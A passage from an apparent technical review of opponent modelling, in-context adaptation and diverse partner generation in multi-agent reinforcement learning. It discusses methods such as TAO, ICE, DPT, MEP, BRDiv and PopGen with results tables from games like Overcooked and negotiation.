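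The opponent model is a transformer, a network that processes sequences. It takes up to 50 of the learner's past observations and outputs a heatmap, which gives each cell a probability of being the opponent's destination. After an episode, the program labels each step with the next food that the opponent reached, which it treats as the destination. It blurs each label slightly, so that a prediction one cell away is penalised less than a distant one. The learner's Q-network receives the heatmap as an extra layer of the map, alongside the layers for walls and food.

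The model first has to train on recorded games between simple programs. Otherwise, its early heatmaps are close to noise, and the Q-network learns to ignore them and rarely recovers.

Petran and Edelkamp compared this agent with the same Q-network without the heatmap. They trained both agents against a forager that heads for the nearest food and turns away if the learner seems closer to it. They estimated action values with a one-step method, which uses one observed reward and then the network's own estimate of what follows, and a three-step method, which uses three observed rewards before that estimate.

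With the three-step method on the sparse map, the agent with the opponent model obtained 95% of the game value when it could see two steps and 99.9% when it could see five, while the baseline obtained 77% to 88%. On the dense map, both reached about 100%, because a player who loses one piece of food can quickly find another. The agent with the opponent model never collapsed, but the one-step baseline was unstable. On the sparse map, one of its runs with short vision collapsed, and all three with longer vision finished below half the game value.

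They then tested the trained agents against two other opponents. A forager picks a random piece of food and heads for it until someone has eaten it. A tracker sees the whole map and goes to the food nearest the learner whenever it can get there first. With the three-step method, the model kept an advantage of 0.31 to 0.52 pieces of food against the new forager, but only 0.02 to 0.12 against the tracker.

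Their explanation is that a forager's movements reveal its destination, a fact about the map that the learner doesn't otherwise know. The tracker's destination depends on the learner's own position, which the learner already knows. The new forager was new only to the Q-network, though, because the opponent model had seen the same program in its preparatory training data.

### Blanking the prediction

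An agent with an opponent model may score higher because it uses the model's predictions during play, or because the model made training steadier and produced a better policy. To separate these effects, Petran and Edelkamp set the heatmap to zero during testing and left the rest of the trained agent unchanged. Any remaining advantage cannot come from predictions made during play.

The table gives the advantage over the baseline on the sparse map, in pieces of food per episode.

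| Opponent | Vision | Three-step | Three-step, blanked | One-step | One-step, blanked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training forager | 2 | +0.64 | −0.47 | +0.71 | +0.28 |
| Training forager | 5 | +0.41 | −0.07 | +1.50 | +0.84 |
| New forager | 2 | +0.31 | −0.37 | +0.66 | +0.42 |
| New forager | 5 | +0.52 | +0.28 | +1.16 | +0.92 |
| Tracker | 2 | +0.12 | −0.26 | +0.52 | +0.52 |
| Tracker | 5 | +0.02 | −0.10 | +1.13 | +0.87 |

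With the three-step method, where the baseline also trained well, blanking the heatmap removed the whole advantage in five of six cases, so the policy had come to rely on the heatmap during play. With the one-step method, some advantage remained against every opponent after blanking, so the model had also helped to produce a better policy. That better policy accounts for most of the large one-step advantage against the tracker.

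Blanking the heatmap probably overstates the value of its predictions. The heatmap's probabilities always add up to one during training, so the network has never seen a map of zeros. The network's performance can fall because the information is gone or because the unfamiliar input disrupts its calculations. Replacing the heatmap with one from another episode would have kept the input realistic while removing most of the information. There were also only three runs per setting, and the short-vision, one-step figures leave out the baseline run that collapsed.

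The steadier training may not come from modelling the opponent either. The transformer receives 50 past observations and the baseline doesn't, so any useful summary of them might have had the same effect. A related test suggests that access to history matters. Petran and Edelkamp gave both agents a simple map of estimated food and opponent positions, updated whenever something came into view. Against the training forager, the model's advantage, averaged over the one-step and three-step methods, fell from 0.96 to 0.04 with longer vision, but only from 0.90 to 0.60 with short vision. When the learner could see reasonably far, remembering positions was almost as good as predicting destinations.

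### Explicit or implicit

One argument for explicit models is that their training labels are easy to get in simulation, where the trainer can record everything the opponent sees and does. The treasure hunt shows how much such labels can help when rewards are an indirect signal. Sun and colleagues object that the labels are not always available, for instance when an opponent comes from a third party and uses an unknown observation format. They trained their action predictor only on the learner's return. The learner eventually performed nearly as well as a version given the opponents' real policies, but it learned more slowly. In a game with five predators and two prey, it took 30% of the training period to reach the best score of a standard method, compared with 17% for the informed version.

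Sun and colleagues also report that the predictor's outputs moved closer to the opponents' true action probabilities. This is surprising, because the return doesn't determine which output stands for which action. Swapping two outputs along with the policy's corresponding inputs wouldn't change the learner's behaviour. The scores are therefore better evidence for the method than the apparent accuracy of its predictions.

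Another argument for an explicit belief is that people can inspect it. LIAM's decoder identified the other player's action with over 90% accuracy after ten steps. In chicken, the permanent part of MeLIBA's belief separated the three opponents, and the temporary part counted how often the players had swerved. An accurate belief is useful for finding faults, but its accuracy doesn't show that the policy acts on it. Testing whether it does requires an intervention such as blanking, and Petran and Edelkamp's results show how much the outcome can vary between training methods.

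The main argument against explicit models is that effort goes into modelling details that don't affect the best response. The evidence supports this when the prediction target is badly chosen. Action labels made DRON-MoE worse in quiz bowl, and OMG did worse than a policy with no opponent model in one version of predator-prey when it predicted future states. MIX reduces the problem by learning which predictions to use, but someone still has to choose the four candidate predictions.

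A wrong model can also make the policy worse. In *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026), a learner improves its policy by calculating how learned models of its opponents would respond. When it trained the models and the policy together, only one of three runs succeeded. Seven of ten succeeded when the learner first played 100 episodes at random, fitted the models to that data and then froze them. These are few runs, but Petran and Edelkamp also had to train their model in advance. Early errors seem to be a practical problem for methods that train the model and the policy together.

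*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) argues that explicit models have to infer a whole policy from a limited history, while many implicitly trained agents have no explicit mechanism for adapting to new opponents during play. Memory can provide such a mechanism without a separate model, as Mon-Williams and colleagues showed in Overcooked. Halfway through a 600-step episode, they replaced a partner who was faster at preparing ingredients with one who was faster at serving soup. Their recurrent agent, which had learned only from task rewards, moved the new partner mostly to serving, and the rate of soup deliveries recovered. It had practised adapting to a switch of partner in half of its training episodes.

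## Sequence models that adapt from the history of play

The recurrent agent in Overcooked learned to adjust to its partner by playing whole episodes and collecting rewards. A transformer can instead learn to adapt from records of other agents' games, by training to predict the recorded player's next action from everything that came before. During a match its weights stay fixed, and its behaviour changes only because its input, the context, grows with every move. Researchers call this in-context adaptation.

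Usually the learner plays a series of games against one opponent, and the context carries over from one game to the next. The whole series counts as one episode because the opponent is drawn at random only once, at the start.

### Whose actions the network predicts

Suppose the records contain games against opponents μ₁, …, μₙ, and πₖ is the policy of the player who faced μₖ. With enough data and capacity, the network learns to predict action a after history h with probability

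M(a | h) = Σₖ βₕ(k) πₖ(a | h),

where βₕ(k) is the probability, in the training records, that h came from a game against μₖ. This is the formula for Kuhn's stand-in opponent, applied to the learner's side. Nobody tells the network who the opponent is, but it often has to infer this to predict well. How well it then plays depends on whose actions the records contain.

Laskin and colleagues introduced Algorithm Distillation (AD) in 2022. It trains a network on complete training runs, one for each opponent in the population. Each run contains, in order, the games a reinforcement learning algorithm played against that opponent as it improved from random play. Given part of a run, the network has to predict slightly better play than it has seen so far, so it should keep improving when it acts on its own predictions. It also copies the algorithm's exploration, and nothing in the training encourages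 it to play better than the algorithm did at the end of the run.

The Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT), which Lee and colleagues introduced in 2023, is trained to predict the best action against an opponent in a given situation. Its context is a separate set of moves and outcomes, in any order, from games against the same opponent. M(a | h) is then the probability that a is the best action, and a player that picks actions with these probabilities is doing posterior sampling. *Learning How to Infer Partial MDPs for In-Context Adaptation and Exploration* (2023) describes the general method, in which the learner draws one possible model from its posterior, acts for a while as if that model were true, then updates the posterior and draws again.

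Posterior sampling is not Bayes-optimal. In the earlier game with actions A, B and C, it plays A or B with equal probability and never the safe action C, so it earns 0 on average instead of 1. In the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, it does better than Q-Mixing when the opponent is a cooperator with probability 0.2. If it draws a new identity each round, it defects with probability 0.2, which often tests the opponent by accident. Its expected total is then about 33.0 points, compared with 32 for Q-Mixing and 34.4 for the optimum.

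The formula for M also causes a problem if the recorded player was using best responses, because that player's own moves are then evidence about the opponent. In the prisoner's dilemma, a defection in round 1 would appear only in games against the cooperator. A network that happened to defect in round 1 could therefore identify its opponent as the cooperator on the basis of its own move. The classifier in Q-Mixing had the same weakness.

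A transformer can, in principle, carry out an algorithm for learning to play games. In *Transformers as Game Players*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024) construct one that exactly reproduces V-learning, an algorithm for two-player zero-sum games, without seeing the opponent's actions. They also prove that transformers trained on records of V-learning can approximate a Nash equilibrium in a new game. Approximating an equilibrium is a different goal from finding a best response to the opponent at hand.

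### A curriculum of opponents to exploit

*In-Context Exploiter for Extensive-Form Games* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applies AD to card games. In-Context Exploiter (ICE) is a single transformer that can take any player's seat. Some of its training opponents choose their action probabilities at random in every situation, and others are intermediate strategies that equilibrium-finding algorithms, including PSRO, produce before reaching a solution. The standard algorithm PPO then learns to beat each opponent separately, and the transformer trains on the records of these runs.

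ICE differs from plain AD in the order of its training opponents. Strategies closer to equilibrium are generally harder to exploit, so the transformer trains against the intermediate strategies in the order the algorithms produced them. Li and colleagues insert the random opponents, which are mostly easy to beat, at regular intervals. They also return to earlier opponents occasionally so that the network doesn't forget them.

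The experiments tested ICE in Kuhn poker, Leduc poker and five-card goofspiel, each with two or three players. Within a limited number of games, ICE earned more than an equilibrium strategy and more than PPO learning from scratch against the same opponent. PPO sometimes caught up in the simpler games. In Leduc poker, ICE also beat a network that had trained on the same opponents and then updated its weights during the match. Without the curriculum, the transformer still adapted in two-player Kuhn poker but earned less. A longer context made little difference in that game but helped in three-player goofspiel.

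Against an equilibrium opponent, ICE did about as well as both the equilibrium strategy and the best response. It couldn't have done much better, because in a two-player zero-sum game no player can win more than the value of the game against an exact equilibrium strategy. The test on new opponents is less demanding than it sounds, because Li and colleagues sampled 20 strategies at random, and the training population already included random strategies.

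### Transformer Against Opponents

Jing, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Offline Opponent Modeling with In-Context Learning*, combine a transformer with an explicit opponent model. Their system, Transformer Against Opponents (TAO), trains entirely on recorded games between known opponents and approximate best responses to them. It has two parts:

1. An encoder turns an opponent's trajectory into embeddings. One loss rewards embeddings that help to predict the opponent's actions in another game. A second loss pulls together trajectories of the same opponent and pushes apart those of different ones.
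2. A decoder predicts the best-responding player's next action from the embeddings and the current game. In training, the encoder reads short consecutive passages from several of the opponent's games, because a style of play may show only over several moves and may vary between games.

During a match, TAO keeps the opponent's most recent games in a window and feeds passages from them to the encoder.

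Jing and colleagues prove that TAO is equivalent to posterior sampling over opponents if the network is "consistent" (roughly, it has learned the conditional probabilities in its training data exactly) and the opponent's observations in those data are independent of its policy. The second assumption is doubtful in most games with several moves. An attacking soccer player, for example, sees different positions from a defending one. They also prove that the sampling procedure converges if the opponent belongs to the training population, and that it reaches the optimum if ordinary posterior sampling does, but this guarantee doesn't cover new opponents.

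In experiments on a small soccer game and a three-player particle game, the opponent switched to another policy every 50 games without warning, over 2,500 games. The training population contained five policies, and three others were new. The table gives average returns for one choice of these policies. Prompt-DT is a transformer that reads only the learner's side of earlier games.

| Method | Soccer, familiar | Soccer, new | Particle game, familiar | Particle game, new |
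| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TAO | 0.51 | 0.55 | 105.6 | 109.5 |
| TAO without encoder pre-training | 0.46 | 0.52 | 69.3 | 81.5 |
| LIAM | 0.43 | 0.47 | 83.6 | 60.5 |
| MeLIBA | 0.38 | 0.41 | 72.4 | 48.5 |
| DRON-MoE | 0.15 | 0.38 | 94.2 | 20.5 |
| Prompt-DT | 0.48 | 0.36 | 66.9 | −10.1 |

TAO scored slightly higher against new opponents than against familiar ones, so the new ones were probably easier to beat. Comparing the methods is more informative. In the particle game, TAO's lead over the older methods was much larger against new opponents than against familiar ones. With another choice of policies, LIAM equalled TAO against familiar opponents in that game (33.5 each) but scored less than half as much against new ones.

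TAO's encoder also needs access to the opponent's own observations, actions and rewards, including during the match. In poker, these would include the opponent's cards. Prompt-DT has no such access, and Jing and colleagues suggest that this is why it did poorly against new opponents.

Two related systems make the opponent model part of each decision. The transformer in *Self-Confirming Transformer for Belief-Conditioned Adaptation in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) generates a belief about the opponent, then an action based on that belief. *Opponent Modeling with In-context Search*, by Jing, Liu and colleagues, trains a transformer both to imitate the opponent and to respond to it, and adds a search before each move.

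### Hand-written partners in OvercookedV2

Tests with unfamiliar partners in a cooperative game gave much worse results. Jing and colleagues tested AD and DPT in ICRL4AHT, the 2026 benchmark that keeps each partner's policy fixed. The benchmark uses OvercookedV2, in which two cooks each see only a 5 × 5 patch of the kitchen and the recipe can change after every correct delivery. A correct dish earns 20 points and a wrong one loses 20. In some kitchens, a player must give up 5 points to see the recipe for ten steps.

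The training partners were 80 policies produced by reinforcement learning. The test partners were hand-written programs of four types, with five variants of each. The least capable type does little without help, while the most capable can complete orders alone. Each learner played 100 games with each partner. The table gives average returns over all the test partners and includes a player that acts at random for comparison.

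| Kitchen | Used in training | AD | DPT | Random play |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coord simple | Yes | 12.5 | 12.5 | 7.7 |
| Coord ring | Yes | 13.0 | 13.0 | 11.6 |
| Test simple | Yes | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.4 |
| Test wide | Yes | −7.9 | −15.9 | 0.0 |
| Demo simple | Yes | 13.0 | 13.0 | 12.4 |
| Demo wide | Yes | 5.5 | 9.1 | 0.2 |
| Asymmetric, right | No | 4.4 | 13.2 | 11.7 |
| Cramped, down | No | 0.8 | 0.6 | 4.3 |

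DPT scored below random play in two of the eight kitchens, and AD did so in three. In the six familiar kitchens, AD averaged 8.1, while DPT and random play both averaged 7.4. In the two new kitchens, random play averaged 8.0, DPT 6.9 and AD 2.6. Returns stayed flat over the 100 games in almost every setting, and the last 20 games were on average little better than the first 20.

Most of these averages reflect the partners more than the learners. In four of the familiar kitchens, random play earned between 35 and 40 points beside the most capable partner, who was evidently doing the work. In those kitchens, AD and DPT earned zero beside the two least capable types. Jing and colleagues did not report what a best response to each test partner would earn, so it is unclear how much a learner could have gained by adapting. One would also expect a flat curve if the learner had already reached the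 maximum or had recognised its partner during the first game.

The clearest failure was in the wide test kitchen, where DPT averaged −23.4 with the least capable partner, the equivalent of more than one wrong dish per game. Random play scored 0.0 there, probably because a random player almost never finishes a dish. The trained agents had learned to cook, but they often delivered the wrong dish.

### Possible causes of the failure

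One possible explanation is that the test partners differed from the training partners. In the same situation, a trained partner and a hand-written one typically chose different actions more than half the time. But when Jing and colleagues tested the networks with new partners produced by reinforcement learning, returns were only moderately better and still did not improve strongly over repeated games. The change of partners therefore explains some of the low scores, but not the lack of adaptation.

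The learner's limited vision could also be responsible, since it often cannot see what its partner is doing. Giving the networks the partner's actions raised AD's average in the wide test kitchen from −7.9 to −3.6 and DPT's from −15.9 to −11.8, still below random play. Across the two new kitchens, the same change lowered AD's average from 2.6 to −0.5.

This experiment doesn't test another effect of limited vision. DPT's context contains only finished games, and it receives only a single observation of the current game, so it has no record of a recipe that has gone out of sight. The expert that supplied its training labels had a recurrent memory. This difference could explain some of DPT's wrong deliveries. AD does retain the history of the current game, and it did less badly than DPT in the wide test kitchen, but it also failed to improve from game to game.

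Jing and colleagues also tried larger networks, longer training and a recurrent version of AD, but these helped modestly at best. Extending the context from 500 to 2,000 steps improved DPT's average in the wide test kitchen from −15.9 to −8.7 but left AD's almost unchanged. Even 10,000 steps, about 100 games, did not change the overall pattern of results. Another method, trained on the same data to maximise return instead of predicting actions, averaged 8.3 in the familiar kitchens and 3.4 in the new ones. Jing and colleagues conclude that current sequence models struggle to infer who their partner is.

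However, all these variants relied on the same collection of training runs, and the way these were recorded may be part of the problem. The algorithm that produced the runs practised in 1,024 copies of the kitchen at once, in games of 400 steps, but each record contains only the first 100 steps of each game in one copy. The algorithm therefore learned from about 410,000 steps of play for every 100 steps recorded. The records show the player improving but omit most of the experience that caused the improvement. A network trained on them can learn that play gets better over time, but it has little opportunity to learn how to use a partner's behaviour to improve.

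Jing and colleagues may have made this worse by keeping, from each run, the 128 copies with the best final returns and the largest improvement. Since the same network was playing in all 1,024 copies, the differences between them were largely due to luck. An experiment with a single copy, recorded in full, would show whether the data are the cause.

ICE and TAO were tested under very different conditions from those of the benchmark, so the benchmark doesn't contradict their results. ICE played small card games against opponents that partly resembled its training population. TAO had direct access to its opponents' observations and actions.

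### Simulating the opponent with a language model

A large language model has already been trained on a vast amount of text, so it may be able to imitate an opponent from a few examples of its behaviour. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, use this ability in two repeated negotiation games. In one, a buyer with a budget of 63 bargains with a seller whose cost is 43, and neither knows the other's limit. In the other, two players trade resources they value differently. Each negotiation lasts up to ten turns, and the players remember earlier negotiations.

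Memory alone was usually not enough for language models to improve over repeated negotiations. Liu and colleagues had two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash negotiate 20 times under each of 49 combinations of instructions such as "be cunning" or "be fair". In most combinations, the average reward in the last five negotiations was about the same as in the first five.

Their method adds the following steps before each message:

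1. The model reviews the earlier negotiations, proposes five different strategies and writes a message for each.
2. A second language model reads the history, summarises how the opponent behaves and takes its part. When it is unsure how the opponent would respond, its instructions are to assume the outcome that favours the learner.
3. The two models play out the rest of the negotiation for each of the five messages.
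4. The learner sends the message that led to the highest simulated reward.

This is an approximate form of fictitious play, in which the second model represents the opponent's average past behaviour.

Liu and colleagues also analyse how errors in the opponent model affect returns. Suppose that, whatever has happened so far, the total variation distance between the model's probabilities and the true ones is bounded at each of the opponent's turns. With rewards between 0 and 1, the model's estimate of any policy's return is then wrong by at most the sum of these bounds. They state the same limit for the return lost by playing the best response to the model, but the correct limit is twice as large. For example, suppose an accepted offer earns a reward of 1, and the opponent accepts one offer with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.4. If the model predicts 0.5 for both, each prediction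 is wrong by 0.1, but either offer is a best response to the model, and choosing the worse one lowers the expected return by 0.2.

The table shows how much the method added to the reward of three language models playing against Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged over ten runs. The figure in brackets is the largest gain from any alternative, including longer reasoning and letting the model judge the five messages without simulation. The researchers do not define the units they use for these gains.

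| Role | Claude Sonnet 4 | Qwen3 | Llama 3.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Buyer | 3.0 (2.0) | 10.0 (4.1) | 4.8 (0.3) |
| Seller | 2.8 (2.8) | 18.5 (18.1) | 14.7 (10.6) |
| Trader, moving first | 30.7 (28.0) | 9.0 (2.0) | 13.3 (6.0) |
| Trader, moving second | 1.9 (1.6) | 29.7 (26.1) | 6.1 (10.3) |

Opponent simulation came first in 11 of the 12 cases, sometimes narrowly. Only three of these leads exceed the two error margins combined: Qwen3 as buyer and as second trader, and Llama 3.3 as buyer. The consistency across models and roles is better evidence for the method than most of the individual leads.

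The gains depended on both simulation and proposing different strategies before writing the messages. When Liu and colleagues kept the simulation but sampled the five messages independently, without first proposing strategies, Qwen3's gain as buyer fell from 10.0 to 1.6, and Llama 3.3's gain of 14.7 as seller became a loss of 1.3. Simulation is only used to choose among the candidate messages, so it helps little if they are all much alike.

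Liu and colleagues also found direct evidence that the simulated opponent became more realistic. As the history of negotiations grew, simulations with it more often picked out the same best message as simulations with the real opponent. The method still worked when they changed the price limits before every negotiation, so it had learned something about the opponent's behaviour beyond a particular price.

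## Generating the opponents to train against

All the methods so far need a population to train against. The easiest way to produce one is self-play, in which an agent trains with copies of itself. A trainer can repeat this from different random starting weights and keep the resulting agents as the population.

These agents often resemble one another. In *POPGEN*, Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026) trained five populations of four self-play agents in a game where two agents score by meeting at any of four equally good landmarks. Each agent settled mostly on one landmark, and each population covered 2.8 of the four on average. In one population, all four agents preferred the same landmark. Teiletche and colleagues call this mode collapse, but the average coverage is about what chance would produce, since four agents choosing independently at random would cover 2.7 landmarks on average. Covering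 all four by random choice takes more than eight agents on average, because later agents mostly repeat earlier choices.

In Overcooked, the 20 self-play agents also shared a bias, so more training runs would not remove it. About 80% of the subtasks they completed were fetching onions or putting them in the pot, and deliveries rounded to 0% for every agent. This may be because the game rewarded each subtask and the onion subtasks come first.

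A learner trained with such a population can fail with a whole class of partners. *Generating Teammates for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents via Best-Response Diversity* (Rahman, Fosong and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which two players must reach the same landmark, A or B. If all the training partners go to A by different routes, the learner earns the maximum reward by always going to A, but then fails with anyone who goes to B. Rahman and colleagues call the difference between two partners superficial if the same best response works with both.

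### Checkpoints from separate training runs

Fictitious co-play (FCP) adds variation in skill by including partners saved at different stages of training. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, trained 32 self-play agents in Overcooked and saved a checkpoint of each before training, when it reached half its final reward, and at the end. They froze these 96 checkpoints and trained a learner with partners drawn uniformly from them. Saving the additional checkpoints requires no extra training.

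The table gives the average number of deliveries per episode with three kinds of test partner.

| Test partner | All checkpoints | Final agents only | Final agents with varied networks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation of human play | 10.6 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| New self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

The training population already contained untrained agents, so the last row is a weak test of novelty. The first row is better evidence that varied skill helps. In a study with 114 people, FCP also achieved the highest scores, and participants preferred it to every baseline. One baseline had trained with a model that imitated human play, but that model had learned from only half of the data in five recorded games per kitchen.

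FCP relies on random starting weights to produce different conventions and doesn't measure diversity. The checkpoints of one run usually differ in skill rather than convention. If an agent learns to always go to the west landmark, for example, its early checkpoint wanders, its middle one usually goes west and its final one always does. Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that a complex game might need an unrealistically large population.

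Adding checkpoints did not help in PopGen's experiments, which used four training runs instead of 32. Whether or not learners trained with checkpoints, they scored zero with their worst test partner in both the landmark game and Overcooked. This is a harsh test of FCP because the self-play agents in Overcooked had not learned to deliver soup.

### Rewards for behaving differently

A trainer can instead reward the partners for differing from one another. In Maximum Entropy Population-based training (MEP), Zhao, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, average the action probabilities of all the partners:

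π̄(a | s) = (1/n) Σₖ πₖ(a | s).

A partner that takes action a in state s receives the game's reward plus a bonus of −α log π̄(a | s), where π̄ is the population's average policy and α sets the size of the bonus. The bonus is larger for actions the population rarely takes. In effect, the population receives more reward when its average policy is less predictable (has higher entropy).

This entropy is the sum of the average randomness of the individual partners and the disagreement between them. Suppose one partner always goes to landmark A and another always goes to landmark B. Their average policy chooses each landmark half the time, as does the average policy of two partners who each choose A or B with equal probability. The two populations therefore have the same entropy, but only the partners in the first have fixed preferences that a learner could recognise.

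The published measurements suggest that this matters in practice. Overcooked has six actions, so the maximum entropy is ln 6, or about 1.792. In one kitchen, the two largest bonuses produced an entropy of 1.791, so the average policy was almost uniformly random. Zhao and colleagues show a population of five partners. The average policy of five deterministic partners can have an entropy of at most ln 5, or about 1.61, so some of the measured entropy must have come from randomness within individual partners' policies. They also describe a partner that throws an onion into a random spot.

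MEP also changes the mixture while the learner trains. It ranks partners by the learner's current return with them and selects the low-ranked ones more often. With four partners and the weights used in PopGen, the hardest partner gets 40% of the episodes and the easiest 10%. This shifts the objective from the learner's average return towards its return with the hardest partner. However, the ranking uses return instead of regret, so a partner with whom nobody can score gets the most episodes.

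Jing, Li and colleagues (2025), in *An Open-Ended Learning Framework for Opponent Modeling*, reward a different kind of variety. Their framework, Open-Ended Opponent Modeling (OEOM), tries to produce opponents that vary in both strength and style. It starts with six policies and repeats three steps:

1. Train the policies against one another, with a reward for winning and a bonus for a recognisable style. Then replace the weakest opponent with a copy of the strongest.
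2. Train a best response to each opponent, continuing from the responses of the previous iteration, and record how well the opponent does against it.
3. Rank all the opponents produced so far by this result and keep a fifth of them, spaced evenly from weakest to strongest.

After 25 iterations, this leaves 30 of 150 opponents. The style bonus comes from a classifier q that guesses which policy k produced a history. At each step, the opponent receives

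log q(k | hₜ) − log q(k | hₜ₋₁),

so it earns a bonus when its latest behaviour makes it easier to recognise. Added over an episode, these terms leave only the classifier's final confidence. An opponent can therefore earn the full bonus by opening with a distinctive but harmless move and playing like the others afterwards. The bonus may also make the learner's task unrealistically easy, since it favours opponents whose identity is easy to infer.

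Jing and colleagues compared OEOM with 30 hand-written opponents and with 30 self-play agents trained for the same total number of steps. They trained five learning methods, including DRON, LIAM and MeLIBA, on each population in predator-prey, foraging and Overcooked. Each test lasted 900 episodes, with a new opponent every ten episodes.

In predator-prey and Overcooked, most methods did best against unseen opponents after training on OEOM's population. Removing either the strength reward or the style bonus generally lowered the results. Increasing the population from 6 to 42 opponents usually helped, but some of the older methods got worse in predator-prey. A more varied population therefore helps only if the learner can handle the variety. OEOM's opponents stay fixed once generated, so training against them gives no practice against opponents that learn.

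### Partners that require different responses

Rahman and colleagues measure diversity by returns instead of behaviour. Their method, Best-Response Diversity (BRDiv), trains several partners and a separate response to each one. Let Cⱼₖ be the return when partner j plays with the response trained for partner k. BRDiv maximises

Σᵢ Cᵢᵢ + Σᵢ≠ⱼ [(Cᵢᵢ − Cᵢⱼ) + (Cᵢᵢ − Cⱼᵢ)].

The first sum rewards each partner for doing well with its own response. The second rewards partners and responses for doing badly when the partners swap responses. If meeting at a landmark is worth 1, two partners score 2 when both go to A by different routes, and 6 when one goes to A and the other goes to B.

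Under this measure, a somewhat weaker partner is worth including if it requires a new response. In one of the test games, two players must meet in a corner of a 5 × 5 grid. Two corners give a reward of 1 and the other two give 0.75. Ignoring discounting, a set of four partners who each use a different corner scores 24.5, while a set with two partners at each of the better corners scores 20.

A learner that can see its partner may follow it to A or B. This one policy is a best response to both partners, which would make even the difference between A and B superficial. BRDiv avoids this by training each response to fail with the other partners, so the response for A goes to A wherever its partner goes.

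That pressure also allows sabotage. A partner and its response can develop a meaningless opening signal and refuse to cooperate with anyone who doesn't give it. Two such pairs would score 6 even if both met at A, but training with them would teach a learner only the signals.

In three games, learners trained with BRDiv's partners did better with unseen partners than learners trained with partners generated to differ in their actions or trajectories. The test partners were near-optimal players, so the result is only weak evidence of how well the learners would do with beginners.

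CoMeDi, the method in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), makes sabotage harder. It adds partners one at a time and rewards each new partner for playing well with a copy of itself but badly with the most compatible existing partner. In some episodes, the new partner starts with that existing partner, and at a random moment a copy of the new partner takes over the existing partner's role. The new partner receives the rewards from the rest of the episode, so it loses them if it has deliberately ruined the game. In a user study in Overcooked, CoMeDi was the only agent tested that scored higher with people than an expert human partner did.

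### Behaviour described in words

Another approach is to ask a language model for different ways of playing. *LLM-Assisted Semantically Diverse Teammate Generation for Efficient Multi-Agent Coordination* (Li et al., 2025) introduced SemDiv, which generates descriptions of behaviour one at a time, each conditioned on the earlier ones. A language model then writes a reward function for each description, and reinforcement learning trains a partner with that reward.

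PopGen, the system by Teiletche and colleagues, turns the descriptions directly into programs:

1. A language model proposes many more behaviours than needed, such as a cook who specialises in carrying onions to the pot. It then selects the best ones.
2. The model writes each behaviour as a Python program and runs it in the game.
3. A model that can read images judges whether each run matches the description. Another model suggests corrections, and the loop repeats until enough runs match or the attempts run out.

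PopGen measures diversity by converting each description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and averaging the distances between these lists. Independent generation has the same weakness here as in self-play. When the model wrote 30 descriptions without seeing the earlier ones, their diversity was 0.446, compared with 0.728 for PopGen. However, a language model rated the quality of PopGen's descriptions lower, at 12.7 out of 15 compared with 14.5 for the independent ones.

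Differences between descriptions can still be irrelevant to the learner. For example, a cautious onion carrier and a hurried one may need the same help. The programs also don't always behave as described, so a population can be less varied in play than its descriptions suggest. On average, 66% of the programs' runs matched the description, compared with 43% for partners trained on reward functions written by a language model.

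The table compares learners trained on five kinds of population. Each learner played with four hand-written partners it had not met in training. "Worst" is the learner's return with its least successful partner, averaged over five runs.

| Population | Landmark game, average | Landmark game, worst | Overcooked, average | Overcooked, worst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PopGen | 1.70 | 1.41 | 120.9 | 31.2 |
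| CoMeDi | 1.56 | 1.40 | 86.3 | 11.2 |
| MEP | 1.45 | 0.62 | 33.8 | 2.3 |
| FCP | 0.93 | 0.00 | 40.5 | 0.0 |
| Self-play | 1.01 | 0.00 | 63.4 | 0.0 |

PopGen also had the highest average and worst-partner returns in foraging and predator-prey. Its lead in Overcooked is less secure than it looks in the table, because about 70% of its total there came from one test partner, which loads the pot and starts cooking but never serves. With the two partners that only serve soup, CoMeDi earned 141 and 112, while PopGen earned 53 with each. PopGen's worst-partner return also varied greatly between runs, with a standard deviation of 44.6. The test may also favour PopGen, because both the training and test partners were short programs built around recognisable roles.

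Teiletche and colleagues also varied the number of distinct partners in Overcooked from one to eight. They added copies to keep each population at eight, and generated five populations for each number of distinct partners. Diversity rose from 0 with one distinct partner to 0.51 with four, then levelled off. Adding the fourth raised the average return by 34%, and adding more had little further effect.

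The worst-partner return was around zero in every run with one or two distinct partners, but averaged up to 39 with three or more. The proposed explanation is that a larger population is more likely to include someone who resembles the new partner. This fits Overcooked, where a few roles cover most of the work, but more partners would probably be useful in a game with more roles.

### Comparison with human players

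We cannot tell from hand-written test partners whether a population resembles people. Models that imitate human play can also miss some of the ways people play. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compared people in Overcooked with models trained on their recorded games, measuring each player's share of the cooking and deliveries. The models' shares covered only part of the range found among people.

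Two other projects use human data to guide generation. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) trains a generative model on simulated partners, adjusts it with a small amount of human play and samples new partners from it. *Algorithmic Prompt Generation for Diverse Human-like Teaming and Communication* (2025) measures how human teams differ, for example in how they divide the work, then searches for language-model prompts that produce agents that vary in similar ways.

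Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026), in *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, build partners that imitate human limitations rather than human decisions. In their version of the game Lunar Lander, the learner controls a spacecraft's main engine and its partner controls the side thrusters. The partner sees the game 80 to 110 milliseconds late on average, takes another 60 to 80 to act, and then must wait before its next action. It also misses small changes in speed and tilt. Each of the 45 partners gets its own random limits, within ranges taken from research on human perception and movement, and none is rewarded for being different from the others.

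To compare these partners with people, Simmons and colleagues asked 20 beginners to land the craft alone ten times and measured 22 features of their play. On a measure of distance between groups, the limited agents were 4.12 from the people and ordinary agents were 7.41 away. The limits therefore made the agents more human-like, but a large gap remained, since two random halves of the human group were typically only 1.19 apart.

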